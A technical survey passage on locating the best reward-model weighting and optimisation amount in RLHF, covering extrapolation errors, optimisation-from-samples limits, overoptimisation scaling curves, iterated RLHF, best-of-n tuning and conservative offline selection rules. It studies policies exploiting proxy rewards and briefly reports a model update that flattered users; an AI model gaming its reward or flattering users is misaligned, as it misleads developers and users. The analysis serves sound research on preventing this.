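Suppose the true evaluation reward is the same everywhere and the developer searches from −2 to 2. A fitted line has some slope by chance, so its argmax is always at one end of the search range, as far from the data as the search allows. The prediction there is too high by 0.76σ on average, twice the error for a search from −1 to 1. A fitted quadratic curves upwards in half of all cases, and its argmax is then also at an end of the search range. When it curves downwards, its peak is at −b/(2c), where b and c are the coefficients of x and x². This ratio of two noisy numbers becomes very large when c happens to be close to zero.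 The peak lies beyond the tested range in about one in six of the fits that curve downwards.

These mistakes are harmless when the true evaluation reward is flat. If it fell steeply just beyond x = 1, the same noise would move the argmax in the same way, and the mistakes would lose a lot of reward.

The formula assumes that the true curve belongs to the fitted class. If it doesn't, the prediction has another error that repeated runs can't reduce. The formula also assumes independent measurements, so treating repeated measurements of one run as separate runs makes the standard errors much too small.

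### Where different predictors put their peaks

The Chebyshev polynomials show how little a good fit restricts a flexible curve outside the data. The polynomial of degree n is

Tₙ(x) = cos(n arccos x) for x between −1 and 1, and Tₙ(x) = cosh(n arccosh x) for x above 1.

The Chebyshev polynomial of degree n, Tₙ, stays between −1 and 1 on the interval from −1 to 1. Outside the interval, it grows faster than any other polynomial of the same degree that obeys this limit. T₁₀ is 12 at x = 1.05, 42 at 1.1 and 252 at 1.2. At 1.1, T₂ is only 1.4 and T₃ is 2.0.

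Suppose a developer fits a degree-10 polynomial to runs between −1 and 1, then adds 0.01 × T₁₀, where T₁₀ is the degree-10 Chebyshev polynomial. No prediction within the tested range changes by more than 0.01, which could easily be less than the noise between random seeds. At 1.1, beyond the data by only 5% of the tested range's width, the prediction rises by 0.42. Subtracting the term instead lowers it by the same amount. The three curves fit the data almost equally well, but a search up to 1.1 will probably choose 1.1 for one of them and not for another. Moskovitz and colleagues needed their density mask because they used a polynomial of this degree.

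Other predictors extrapolate less extremely, but in different ways. The earlier worked example had three runs, with evaluation rewards of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.66 at weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the largest permitted weight was 1. Maximising each predictor fitted to these runs gives the following choices.

| Predictor | Argmax | Predicted evaluation reward |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (least squares) | 1.0 | 0.83 |
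| ReLU network that joins the runs with straight segments | 1.0 | 0.78 |
| Quadratic | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| Decision tree that splits halfway between runs | Anywhere from 0.5 to 1.0 | 0.66 |
| Gaussian process, length scale 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Gaussian process, length scale 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.66 |

Unless its slope is exactly zero, a linear model's prediction is highest at the edge of the search range, or at a corner if there are several settings. The developer's choice of range therefore determines the target.

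ReLU networks are built from units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged, so the whole network is piecewise linear. Beyond its last bend in any direction, it is a straight line. Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026) note in *TrustMix* that such networks tend to continue the linear trend towards plus or minus infinity. If the reward was still rising at the edge of the data, the argmax is usually at the edge of the search range, as with a linear model. The networks' flexibility helps them fit the runs but not predict a downturn that no run reached.

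A decision tree divides the settings into boxes and predicts a constant in each, and a tree ensemble combines many such trees. All the boundaries lie between training points, so the prediction stays constant beyond the outermost boundary. An ensemble that averages its trees, such as a random forest, can't predict more than the highest reward in its training data, but its argmax is a plateau that can extend from the best run to the edge of the range. In the example, a search that keeps the first maximum it finds returns 0.5 if it starts from low weights and 1.0 if it starts from high weights.

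A Gaussian process assumes that evaluation rewards at nearby settings are correlated, and its length scale sets how quickly the correlation fades with distance. Far from the data, its prediction returns to the prior mean and its uncertainty to the prior level. The table uses the average of the three rewards as the prior mean. The argmax then stays close to the best run, but how close depends on the length scale, which three runs can hardly determine. But if all the measured rewards are negative and the developer leaves the prior mean at zero, a common default, the highest predictions are far from every run.

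Ziomek and colleagues propose a way to give any trained network a similar fallback. Their method measures how far an input is from the training data and computes a weight T between 0 and 1 that falls as the distance grows. The new prediction is

T × (network's prediction) + (1 − T) × (average prediction on the training data).

Far from the data, the prediction approaches an average, which is lower than the prediction for the best run, so the predicted maximum is less likely to fall there. The researchers point out that training data can't in general determine what happens far from it, so the user has to choose the fallback prediction as an assumption. They also fit the distance weighting on held-out validation data, and a developer with ten training runs could spare very few for that.

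### Interactions that the runs leave undetermined

With two or more settings, the data may leave a predictor free to move its peak even when there is no noise. Suppose all the runs lie on two curves in the plane of settings, and write the curves as g(x, y) = 0 and h(x, y) = 0. The product g × h is zero at every point on either curve. If f is a predictor that fits the data, then

f(x, y) + c × g(x, y) × h(x, y)

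fits them equally well for every value of c. Between the curves the product isn't zero, so c changes the predictions there and can move the peak.

The simplest case is a developer who tests two proxy rewards one at a time. Some runs have weights (x, 0) and others have weights (0, y). The two curves are the axes, and the undetermined term is c × xy, which describes how the two rewards interact. Suppose all the runs agree perfectly with

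f(x, y) = 0.5 + 0.4x − 0.4x² + 0.4y − 0.4y² + cxy.

On either axis the last term is zero, and the evaluation reward peaks at 0.60 with a weight of 0.5. The overall peak depends on c.

| Interaction c | Location of the peak | Evaluation reward there | Evaluation reward at (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.2 | (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| −0.4 | (0.33, 0.33) | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 0 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.70 | 0.70 |
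| 0.4 | (1, 1) | 0.90 | 0.80 |

If c is −1.2, the two proxies interfere with each other and the developer should use only one. If c is 0.4, they reinforce each other and the developer should use both, each at twice the weight that would be best on its own. More runs on the axes can't distinguish these cases, but a single run at (0.5, 0.5) can if the noise is well below 0.1.

Leaving the interaction out of the predictor doesn't avoid the problem, because it amounts to assuming that c = 0. If the developer includes it, the answer depends on the software. When the data don't determine a coefficient, many least-squares routines return the solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. With the original weights, that solution fits every run exactly, with c = 0 and a peak at (0.5, 0.5). If the developer first subtracts 0.5 from each weight, a common step in preparing data, the same routine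 returns a function that also fits every run exactly but has c = −0.11 and a peak at (0.44, 0.44).

In the plane of attained proxy rewards, the paths of single-proxy runs curve and vary somewhat between random seeds, so g × h isn't exactly zero at every measurement. But if it is close to zero at all of them, noise largely determines its coefficient. The number of distinct paths also limits how complicated a surface the data can determine. For ten straight paths, the product of the ten linear functions that define them is a degree-10 polynomial that equals zero at every measurement, so no number of measurements along those paths could determine a general degree-10 polynomial.

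### Functions that are learnable but not optimisable from samples

A better predictor can't always make up for data in the wrong places. In *The Limitations of Optimization from Samples*, Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer (2015) asked whether someone who knows a function's values only at randomly sampled points can find a point where the function is nearly optimal. They found that often no method can, whether or not it fits a predictor, even for functions that are easy to predict on average and easy to optimise for someone who can choose which points to evaluate.

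The simplest theorem of this kind comes from Balkanski and Singer (2017), in *Minimizing a Submodular Function from Samples*. There are n options that can each be on or off, and a function f gives a value between 0 and 1 to every subset of options. The aim is to find a subset with a low value. The function is submodular, meaning that adding an option to a set never increases f by more than adding it to a smaller set inside that one. A class of such functions is α-optimisable from samples if some algorithm, given a number of random subsets and their values that grows only polynomially with n, returns a subset within α of the minimum. The algorithm must succeed for every function in the class, with a probability as close to 1 as one likes. Their Theorem 1 states:

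*Submodular functions with values in [0, 1] are not (1/2 − o(1))-optimisable from samples of the uniform distribution.*

Here o(1) stands for a quantity that goes to zero as n grows, and the uniform distribution includes each option with probability 1/2.

The proof hides a set G of √n "good" options among the n. If a subset S lacks at least one good option, its value is

f(S) = 1/2 + |S|/(2n),

where |S| is the number of options in S. If S contains all of G, its value is only the number of other options in S, divided by 2n. The minimum is therefore 0, at S = G. With n = 100 there are 10 good options, and a random subset contains all of them with probability 1 in 1,024. With n = 10,000 there are 100 good options, and the probability is about 1 in 10³⁰. A feasible sample then almost certainly contains no subset that includes all of G, so every value in it follows the formula 1/2 + |S|/(2n).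 The values don't depend on which options are good, and no algorithm can work that out from them.

A predictor that uses the formula everywhere is right for nearly every random subset, so by the usual standard it has learned the function almost perfectly. Its lowest prediction is 1/2, for the empty set, and that prediction is correct. The predictor's serious error is at the best setting, so the developer gets the predicted result and never learns that a value of 0 was available. This differs from selection bias, where the final policy does worse than predicted.

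Someone who could choose the experiments would solve this problem with n + 1 evaluations: one of the full set, and one of each set that lacks a single option. For n = 100, the full set has a value of 0.45. Removing a good option raises the value to 0.995, and removing any other option lowers it to 0.445, so the good options are easy to identify.

Balkanski and Singer also prove the same limit of 1/2 for samples from any distribution, so the difficulty does not depend on random sampling. Large subsets could reveal the good options, so the proof adds "masking" options that hide the difference between the good options and the others whenever at least one masking option is present. A large subset almost always contains a masking option, while a small subset rarely contains enough good options for the difference to show.

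Balkanski and colleagues had already used masking for the task of maximising a coverage function. Each option covers certain items, and the value of a set of options is the total weight of the items it covers. The developer may choose at most k options. A developer who can evaluate any set can efficiently reach at least 63% of the maximum, and an algorithm can learn to predict most values to within any constant factor. But from samples alone, no algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the maximum for all n, whatever distribution the samples come from.

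Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization*, conclude from these theorems that average accuracy is the wrong requirement. They prove that for several standard search methods it is enough for the predictor to be accurate at the points the search visits. This is a weaker requirement than accuracy everywhere, but the search may visit points outside the support, where the developer has no data to check the predictor's accuracy.

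Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, bound a related error, the probability that a predictor ranks a nearly optimal setting below a clearly worse one. One term in the bound is the ranking error on the training data, two reflect the predictor's flexibility and the limited number of examples, and the last measures the mismatch between the training data and the pairs of settings the developer needs to compare. More data of the same kind doesn't reduce that mismatch. The researchers recommend training predictors to rank settings instead of predicting their rewards, but their theoretical case compares upper bounds, and a tighter bound doesn't guarantee a better choice in a particular problem. Ranking also leaves c undetermined in the example with two proxies, because runs on the axes can't show how a mixed setting ranks against them.

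### What the worst cases imply for two settings

The impossibility theorems concern problems in which the number of options grows, so they are much less of an obstacle for a developer with only two weights to choose. Balkanski and Singer (2017) proved in *The Sample Complexity of Optimizing a Convex Function* that the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with the number of variables, even for convex functions, which are smooth enough to rule out many hidden peaks. With ten values per variable, a full grid has 10 billion points for ten variables but only 100 for two.

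Balkanski and colleagues also give conditions under which samples are sufficient. If a function depends on only a fixed number of options, enough samples reveal it exactly, provided that every combination of those options occurs in the data. Samples are also sufficient if the options don't interact, because each option's average effect then shows how much it contributes. A developer who tests two proxies one at a time meets neither condition unless they have some reason to rule out an interaction. They never ran the combination with both proxies on, even though it would not have been hard to find among so few.

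Smoothness helps if the runs are spread out. Suppose both weights range from 0 to 1, and the evaluation reward at a distance d from its peak is at most d² lower. A developer places 25 runs in a 5-by-5 grid, with weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Wherever the peak is, some run lies within 0.142 of it, so the best of the 25 settings is at most about 0.02 worse than the peak. The developer could use that setting without fitting a predictor, although noise might lead them to pick a slightly worse one. With six weights, a grid with the same spacing would need 15,625 runs.

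Fitting a predictor can improve on the grid by averaging out noise and estimating values between runs. Here too the number of settings matters. *Estimating the minimizer and the minimum value of a regression function*, a 2022 analysis of data at locations that the analyst didn't choose, derives an error bound proportional to

n^(−2β/(2β + d)),

where n is the number of measurements, β describes how smooth the function is, and d is the number of variables. With β = 2, cutting this bound to a quarter takes 8 times as many measurements for two variables and 128 times as many for ten.

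None of this helps if the runs leave most of the square empty. If all 25 runs lie on the two axes, with one weight at zero in each, and the peak is at (0.8, 0.8), the nearest run is at least 0.8 away. Under the same smoothness assumption, the best tested setting could then be 0.64 worse than the peak instead of 0.02. How close a fitted predictor comes to the peak depends on the interaction it assumes between the two weights.

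## Controlled experiments: predicting where more optimisation starts to hurt

A developer with a single reward setting has a curve to fit instead of a surface, so there are no interactions between settings to get wrong. Several groups have studied the simplest such setting, the amount of optimisation, by continuing well past the point where the evaluation reward starts to fall. They usually measure the amount as the distance

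d = √KL(π‖π₀),

the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting model. Because they use a simulated gold reward, they can afford enough measurements to see how well a fitted curve predicts the peak.

### The curves that Gao and colleagues fitted

Gao and colleagues introduced this design in 2022. Their gold model compared pairs of answers and always preferred the one it scored higher. The researchers trained proxy reward models of different sizes on up to 90,000 of these comparisons, and then optimised policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the proxies. They shifted the gold score so that the starting policy averaged zero. Two formulas described how the gold score R changed with distance:

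- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)
- best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy and on the optimisation method. A larger α makes the gold score rise faster, and a larger β makes it start to fall sooner.

The peak is where the slope is zero. For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at

d* = exp(α/β − 1), with a gold score of β exp(α/β − 1).

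For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

d* = α/(2β), with a gold score of α²/(4β).

The researchers tested both formulas beyond the range they had fitted, but the best-of-n test is more convincing. They chose that formula using data only up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the scores well in a later experiment up to n = 60,000. The extrapolation was smaller than the sixtyfold increase in n suggests, because d rose only from 2.4 to 3.2. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the coefficients to the early part of each curve and compared the result with the rest. However, they had already seen the full curves when they chose the formula, and a developer predicting the result at an untried distance would not have that information.

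They also tried replacing log d with log(1 + d). This gives a more plausible curve near the start, where the slope of the chosen formula is infinite, but it extrapolated substantially worse. They therefore relied on measurements at large distances to choose between the two.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and go on rewarding length when it no longer helps. The location of the peak then depends on where a particular reward model becomes inaccurate, so there is little reason to expect it to be the same for another. If the proxy score differed from the gold score only by independent, normally distributed noise, there would be no decline, because selecting for a higher proxy score would always raise the expected gold score, though by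 less than the proxy score suggests.

### How errors in the fit move the peak

With β = 1 and α = 4, the reinforcement-learning formula peaks at d = e³ ≈ 20.1, where the gold score is also 20.1. If a developer overestimates α by 10%, at 4.4, the fitted curve peaks at d = e^3.4 ≈ 30.0, so the developer trains to a KL divergence of about 898 instead of 403. Under the original curve, the gold score at that point is 30.0 × (4 − 3.4) = 18.0, only about 10% below the best possible.

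The forecast is much further off, since the fitted curve predicted 30.0. In the best-of-n formula, the same 10% error would move the peak by only 10% and lower the gold score by 1%, because the peak's location there is proportional to α rather than exponential in α/β.

In general, a developer who trains to k times the best distance gets k(1 − log k) times the peak gold score.

| Distance as a multiple of the best | Gold score as a share of the peak |
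|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85% |
| 0.67 | 94% |
| 1.1 | 99.5% |
| 1.5 | 89% |
| 2 | 61% |
| 2.72 | 0% |
| 3 | −30% |

Missing the best distance from the starting model by 10% hardly matters, because the curve is nearly flat at its peak. Large errors do more harm when they overshoot. Stopping at half the best distance loses 15% of the gain, while stopping at twice the best distance loses 39%, and stopping at three times leaves the policy worse than the starting model. A developer who is unsure where the peak is should therefore aim short of their best guess.

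Whether an error is large depends on how far away the peak is. Overshooting a peak at 20.1 by 10 lowers the gold score by about 11%. With α = 4 and β = 2, as for a less reliable proxy, the peak is at 2.7, where the gold score is 5.4. Overshooting that peak by 10 lowers the gold score to −13.8.

All of this assumes that the fitted formula has the right shape. Suppose the developer's measurements cover distances from 3 to 8 and agree with the first curve below. The other two curves stay within about 5% of it over that range.

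| Curve | Location of its peak | Gold score there if the first curve is true |
|---|---|---|
| d(4 − log d) | 20.1 | 20.1 |
| d(3.68 − 0.8 log d) | 36.6 | 14.6 |
| d(3.49 − 0.196d) | 8.9 | 16.1 |

If the first curve is true, choosing the peak of either of the others loses 20% to 27% of the gold score. But if the third is true and the developer trains to the first curve's peak at 20.1, the gold score is −9.0, whereas stopping at 8.9 would have given 15.5. The fitted curve's flat top does not limit this loss, because the chosen distance is far past the true curve's peak.

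Real measurements may not be enough to tell which shape is right. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The evaluation reward was how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d (the shape of the third curve above) fitted about as well as the formula.

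A developer can often avoid extrapolating for this one setting. A training run reaches smaller distances before larger ones, so the developer can continue until the evaluation reward has clearly fallen, then return to the best saved version of the policy. This takes extra training and evaluation but no separate run for each distance. If the reward model or the policy changes, the developer may be tempted to reuse the old peak, which would again mean relying on a prediction.

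### How the peak moves with the reward model

In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning experiments, the same value of α fit every size of reward model, while β fell smoothly as the reward model grew. A developer can therefore estimate β for a new reward model from the values for other sizes. But the peak is at a distance of exp(α/β − 1), so a small error in β causes a large error in the predicted distance. If α is 4 and the developer estimates β as 1 when it is really 0.9, the predicted peak would be at 20.1 instead of 31.3.

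The researchers found no comparably clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat optimisation as picking the best of many answers whose gold rewards are independent and normally distributed, using M noisy or noiseless comparisons between answers. With a KL budget of K, the average gain over the starting policy is at most

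σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, a larger budget can't raise this limit. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the budget should grow with log M, so ten times as much preference data would justify only about 2.3 more nats of KL divergence.

Aouad and colleagues tested the theory with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached, and log M explained almost as much, 99.0%. These fits concern the height of the peak, so they support the advice about its location only indirectly. The search also stopped at n = 8,192, about 8 nats, so it would have missed any later peak.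 They leave tests with trained policies and human preferences to future work.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, give reasons to doubt that a reward model's accuracy is a good guide to where more optimisation starts to hurt. They trained policies to write stories, using language models as judges to choose the better of two drafts. They compared the policies by Elo rating, a score computed from many pairwise contests, with a gold model of 32 billion parameters picking the winners.

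The researchers saved one judge at several stages of its own training. On a fixed set of story pairs, it agreed with the gold model 79.2% of the time after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300 steps, but the 250-step version produced better policies.

Judges that wrote out their reasoning were more accurate on the fixed set than judges that gave only a verdict. But policies trained with the reasoning judges reached a lower peak in seven of eight matched comparisons and then fell further, by an average of 130 Elo points, compared with 60 for policies trained with the verdict-only judges. The researchers also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so the reasoning may not be the cause.

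Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, likewise report that scores on reward-model benchmarks correlate only weakly with the quality of the resulting policies. Part of the reason may be how widely the rewards vary. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training is slow when a reward model gives a policy's answers nearly equal rewards, however accurate the reward model is. The spread of rewards depends on the policy's answers, so a reward model can work well for one language model and badly for another.

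### How the peak moves with the policy

Gao and colleagues found that their two policy sizes reached the highest gold score at almost the same KL divergence, a result they call counterintuitive. If this held generally, a developer could save compute by finding the peak with a small policy and using the same KL divergence for a large one.

Later results suggest otherwise, with larger policies peaking after fewer training steps. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, Raychev and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 130 and their 4-billion-parameter policy at around step 320. Their two smaller policies peaked near the end of the roughly 460 recorded steps. This doesn't directly contradict the earlier finding, because training steps and KL divergence are different measures and a larger policy may diverge further from its starting point per step. The surviving KL records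 are too incomplete to settle the matter. But a developer who trained the 8-billion-parameter policy for as many steps as the 4-billion-parameter policy took to peak would have gone far past the larger policy's peak.

KL divergence from the starting model doesn't reliably predict overoptimisation across model sizes. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) tests an objective that rewards varied answers instead of closeness to the starting model. The 1-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter policies moved steadily away from their starting models without immediately collapsing. The 2.8-billion-parameter policy was severely overoptimised at similar KL divergences, which a trend fitted only to the other two sizes would have missed.

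Raychev and colleagues' experiments also include a case where the best setting was at the edge of the tested range. They tested five strengths, from 0.1 down to 0.002, for the term that keeps the policy near its starting model. In the runs with KL records, the highest gold Elo rose from 357 at the strongest setting to 1,122 at the weakest. A curve fitted to the five results could easily recommend a weaker setting still, but the researchers decline to name an optimum outside the tested range. Several of their best runs were also at or near their highest score when the records ended, so it is unknown when in training those runs would have peaked.

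### Repeated rounds of RLHF

In iterated RLHF, a developer collects new preference labels on the latest policy's answers, retrains the reward model and optimises the policy again. Each round extends the reward model's training data towards the answers the policy now gives, so optimisation should be able to go further before it starts to hurt.

Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by assuming that α and β stay the same and that the distances covered in successive rounds add up. With k rounds of length d/k, the gold score becomes

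R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

The peak is then k times as far away and k times as high as with one round. This can't continue indefinitely, and the researchers expected the formula to fail once the rounds became short enough.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy, proxy reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters and a gold reward model of 7 billion, mostly with eight random seeds. In the first round, the gold score dropped below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergences, as long as they restarted the policy from the original model each round. Most methods gained little after the third round, whereas the formula predicts steady growth.

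The assumption of constant coefficients evidently failed, since the reward models improved from round to round. The assumption about distances didn't apply to Wolf and colleagues' most successful method, which trained each reward model on the preference data from all rounds so far and restarted the policy each round, so its distance never accumulated. When they instead continued from the latest policy, distances accumulated, but the policy overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered. Its average gold score didn't rise above zero in rounds three and four. Starting partway between the previous round's starting and final policies did better on average, but the seeds that had overoptimised most still didn't recover.

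These results suggest that overshooting does more harm than a single curve shows, because going too far in one round can spoil later rounds if the developer continues from the resulting policy. A peak located in the first round is also out of date in the second, because the developer has replaced the reward model that determined it. Stopping there may still be safe, since the later reward models tolerated larger distances, but it would miss some of the available improvement.

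### Choosing the setting from saved answers

Best-of-n sampling leaves the model unchanged, which makes the best setting much easier to find. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, use this in an algorithm called HedgeTune. The developer draws a large set of answers from the starting model and obtains both the proxy reward and the true reward for each. The algorithm replaces every proxy reward by its percentile u, between 0 and 1. Choosing the best of n answers then favours high percentiles according to the density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the expected true reward is

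f(n) = ∫₀¹ r(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du,

where r(u) is the average true reward of answers at percentile u. HedgeTune looks for the n at which the slope of f is zero. The same saved answers serve for every n, so the developer needs no new run for each setting.

The estimate still involves a form of extrapolation, because it becomes less reliable as n grows, even though all the answers come from the original model. The best of 1,000 answers usually comes from the top few thousandths of the distribution, which contain only a few dozen of the 12,600 answers saved for a prompt. For n = 10,000, the corresponding region contains only a handful.

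Khalaf and colleagues rely on a theorem that f either rises throughout, falls throughout, or has exactly one turning point. They state it for any bounded true reward, which is too general. Suppose the true reward is 1 for answers between the 40th and 60th percentiles and for the top 1%, and 0 for all others. Then

f(n) = 0.6ⁿ − 0.4ⁿ + 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

This rises from 0.210 at n = 1 to 0.220 at n = 2, falls to 0.093 at n = 8 and then climbs towards 1. For best-of-n, the conclusion does hold if the true reward rises and then falls at most once as the proxy percentile increases. That may often be true, but a developer can't assume it. An algorithm that looks for a zero slope could stop at the minor peak or at the bottom of the dip. Evaluating f at many values of n avoids this and takes almost no extra computation once the scores are available.

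The researchers also studied soft best-of-n, which draws one of the n answers at random, with a parameter λ setting how strongly the draw favours higher-scoring answers. In a constructed example, the proxy and true rewards disagreed only on the top 5% of 60,000 answers. With n above about 50, soft selection with a well-chosen λ earned about 10% more true reward than always taking the highest-scoring answer. In a more realistic test, they trained small proxies on a gold model's labels, using four seeds for each amount of data, with and without 25% of the labels corrupted. Where the gold reward peaked and then fell, tuning n or λ recovered the peak.

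A fixed λ is less dependable. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies soft selection to models that turn images and instructions into actions. With 75 candidates, none of the four strengths it tests was best for both safety and task success under every type of scoring error. HedgeTune would choose λ from true-reward data, but the need to obtain that data is its main drawback. A developer who can obtain the true reward for thousands of saved answers can locate the peak for best-of-n. The result doesn't carry over to reinforcement learning, which changes the model and soon produces answers that are rare or absent in the saved set.

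### What a simulated gold reward can show

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxies, to imitate how human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture. This setup can show that a policy may improve on its training reward while its score from the gold model falls. It also allows fair comparisons between methods, because the same gold model scores all of them.

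The experiment can't show where the peak would be if people judged the answers. Gao and colleagues point out that their gold model doesn't capture any mismatch between the labels and what people want, and warn that different reward models may make similar mistakes. If the proxy and the gold model overrate the same answers, the gold score keeps rising while human ratings fall, so the measured peak comes later than the peak in human ratings.

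The gold score can differ from common sense. In one of the paper's examples, the riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water, the gold model gave "A sponge" a score of 0.48. It gave a higher score, 0.55, to an answer describing a pothole as a structural vulnerability that damages passing vehicles.

Raychev and colleagues checked their gold model more directly and found that it agreed with readers' votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human-written stories. That figure doesn't measure its reliability on stories from heavily optimised policies. In one configuration, 94% of the stories from the policy's highest-rated stage began with the same line. When a different language model compared the best policies from the two kinds of judge, it preferred the verdict-only side in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to confirm the gold model's ranking.

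Human evaluation doesn't entirely remove the problem. In *Lecture 9*, Lambert describes an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew three days later because the model flattered users and endorsed almost anything they said. Users in the comparison tests had preferred the update, and its offline benchmark results were good. Some expert testers had said that it "felt off", but OpenAI had no evaluation that tracked sycophancy. OpenAI could have fitted a curve to those users' preferences, located its peak correctly, and still released the same update.

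## Controlled experiments: cautious selection rules on problems with a known answer

Engineers who design proteins or robots face a problem similar to the developer's. They have records of past designs, each with a measured score, and want a better design without paying for many more experiments. Researchers call this offline model-based optimisation. A selection method takes a fixed dataset of inputs x with scores y and returns a new input. A true function f, to which the method has no access, then gives the new input's score. In a benchmark, researchers can compute f and so measure how much a selection rule gains or loses.

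The simplest method fits a predictor and picks the design with the highest predicted score. Trabucco, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Design-Bench*, warn that this tends to find designs that "fool" the predictor, much as adversarial images fool a classifier. Unlike Bayesian optimisation, an offline method can't use new measurements to correct the predictor before the final score, so researchers have tried to build caution into the selection rule.

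### Three kinds of caution

A developer can refuse to search outside the support. The rule is then

maximise μ(x) subject to p(x) ≥ c,

where μ(x) is the predicted evaluation reward, p(x) estimates how densely the runs cover the neighbourhood of x, and c is a cut-off. Moskovitz and colleagues' mask worked this way, and some methods for choosing training-data mixtures use a KL penalty for a similar purpose. With many variables it is hard to estimate a density directly, so several offline methods train a generative model on the tested designs and search among the designs it produces. Conditioning by adaptive sampling (CbAS) repeatedly retrains such a model on its own samples, with more weight on those that the predictor expects to exceed a threshold.

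A hard cut-off treats every setting inside it alike, so a barely supported setting can win with a slightly higher prediction. Maximising a lower confidence bound makes the penalty gradual:

maximise μ(x) − κσ(x).

Here σ(x) is the estimated standard deviation of the prediction's error at x, and κ sets the degree of caution. With κ = 0 the rule is the plain argmax. A Gaussian process supplies both quantities:

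μ(x) = m + kᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹(y − m)

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − kᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹k

In these formulas, m is the prior mean, K contains the assumed covariances between the runs, k contains those between x and each run, k(x, x) is the prior variance at x, and s is the standard deviation of the noise. In the earlier example with runs at weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, a Gaussian process with a length scale of 0.4 had its highest prediction at 0.68. With a prior standard deviation of 0.1, no noise and κ = 2, the lower bound peaks at about 0.61, which is almost the same weight as the best run.

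An ordinary neural network has no σ. A common substitute is to train several networks and maximise the lowest of their predictions.

*Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) presents COMs, a method that trains the predictor itself to give unfamiliar inputs low scores.

1. Draw a design x₀ and its score y from the dataset.
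2. Starting from x₀, take 50 steps uphill on the current predictor, using x ← x + η∇μ(x), where η is the step size. Call the end point x_T.
3. Adjust the network to reduce ½(μ(x₀) − y)² + α[μ(x_T) − μ(x₀)].
4. Repeat the first three steps until training ends.
5. Start from the best design in the dataset, take 50 steps uphill on the finished predictor, and return the end point.

The squared term fits the data. The α term lowers the prediction at the point where a search would end, and raises it at x₀ to keep the network from underestimating everything. If α is too small, the predictor still overestimates unfamiliar designs, and if it is too large, the search never leaves the dataset. Trabucco and colleagues therefore rescale the scores, limit how far the average prediction at the end points may exceed the average at the data, and let α adjust to enforce that limit. α thus acts as a Lagrange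 multiplier, like the adjustable weights in ξ-PPO. They used one limit for all their continuous tasks and another for all their discrete ones.

The researchers prove, under several assumptions, that the predictor doesn't overestimate unfamiliar inputs close to the data. The proof doesn't cover distant inputs, so the final search takes only as many steps as the searches during training. This limit can matter more than the penalty. If the predictor is a straight line with slope b, the 50 steps raise the prediction by 50ηb², so the penalty flattens the line but never reverses it. The line still peaks at the edge of the search range, and only the step limit keeps the choice near the best run.

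### A guarantee for the lower bound

Suppose the true evaluation reward is always within κσ(x) of the prediction. Let x* be the best setting, x̂ the plain argmax and x_L the setting with the highest lower bound. Then

f(x_L) ≥ μ(x_L) − κσ(x_L) ≥ μ(x*) − κσ(x*) ≥ f(x*) − 2κσ(x*).

The outer inequalities follow from the assumption about the error, and the middle one holds because no setting has a higher lower bound than x_L. For the plain argmax, the developer knows only that μ(x̂) ≥ μ(x*), which gives

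f(x̂) ≥ μ(x̂) − κσ(x̂) ≥ μ(x*) − κσ(x̂) ≥ f(x*) − κσ(x*) − κσ(x̂).

The possible loss from the plain argmax also depends on the uncertainty at the point it selects. If κσ is 0.02 at the best setting and 0.30 at the argmax, the lower-bound choice loses at most 0.04, while the plain argmax may lose up to 0.32.

The guarantee is weak when the best setting is far from all the runs, because σ(x*) is then large. But the proof works for any setting in place of x*. For example, if κσ is 0.01 at the best tested setting, the lower-bound choice is at most 0.02 worse than that setting. A developer can calculate this bound in advance without knowing where the true peak is.

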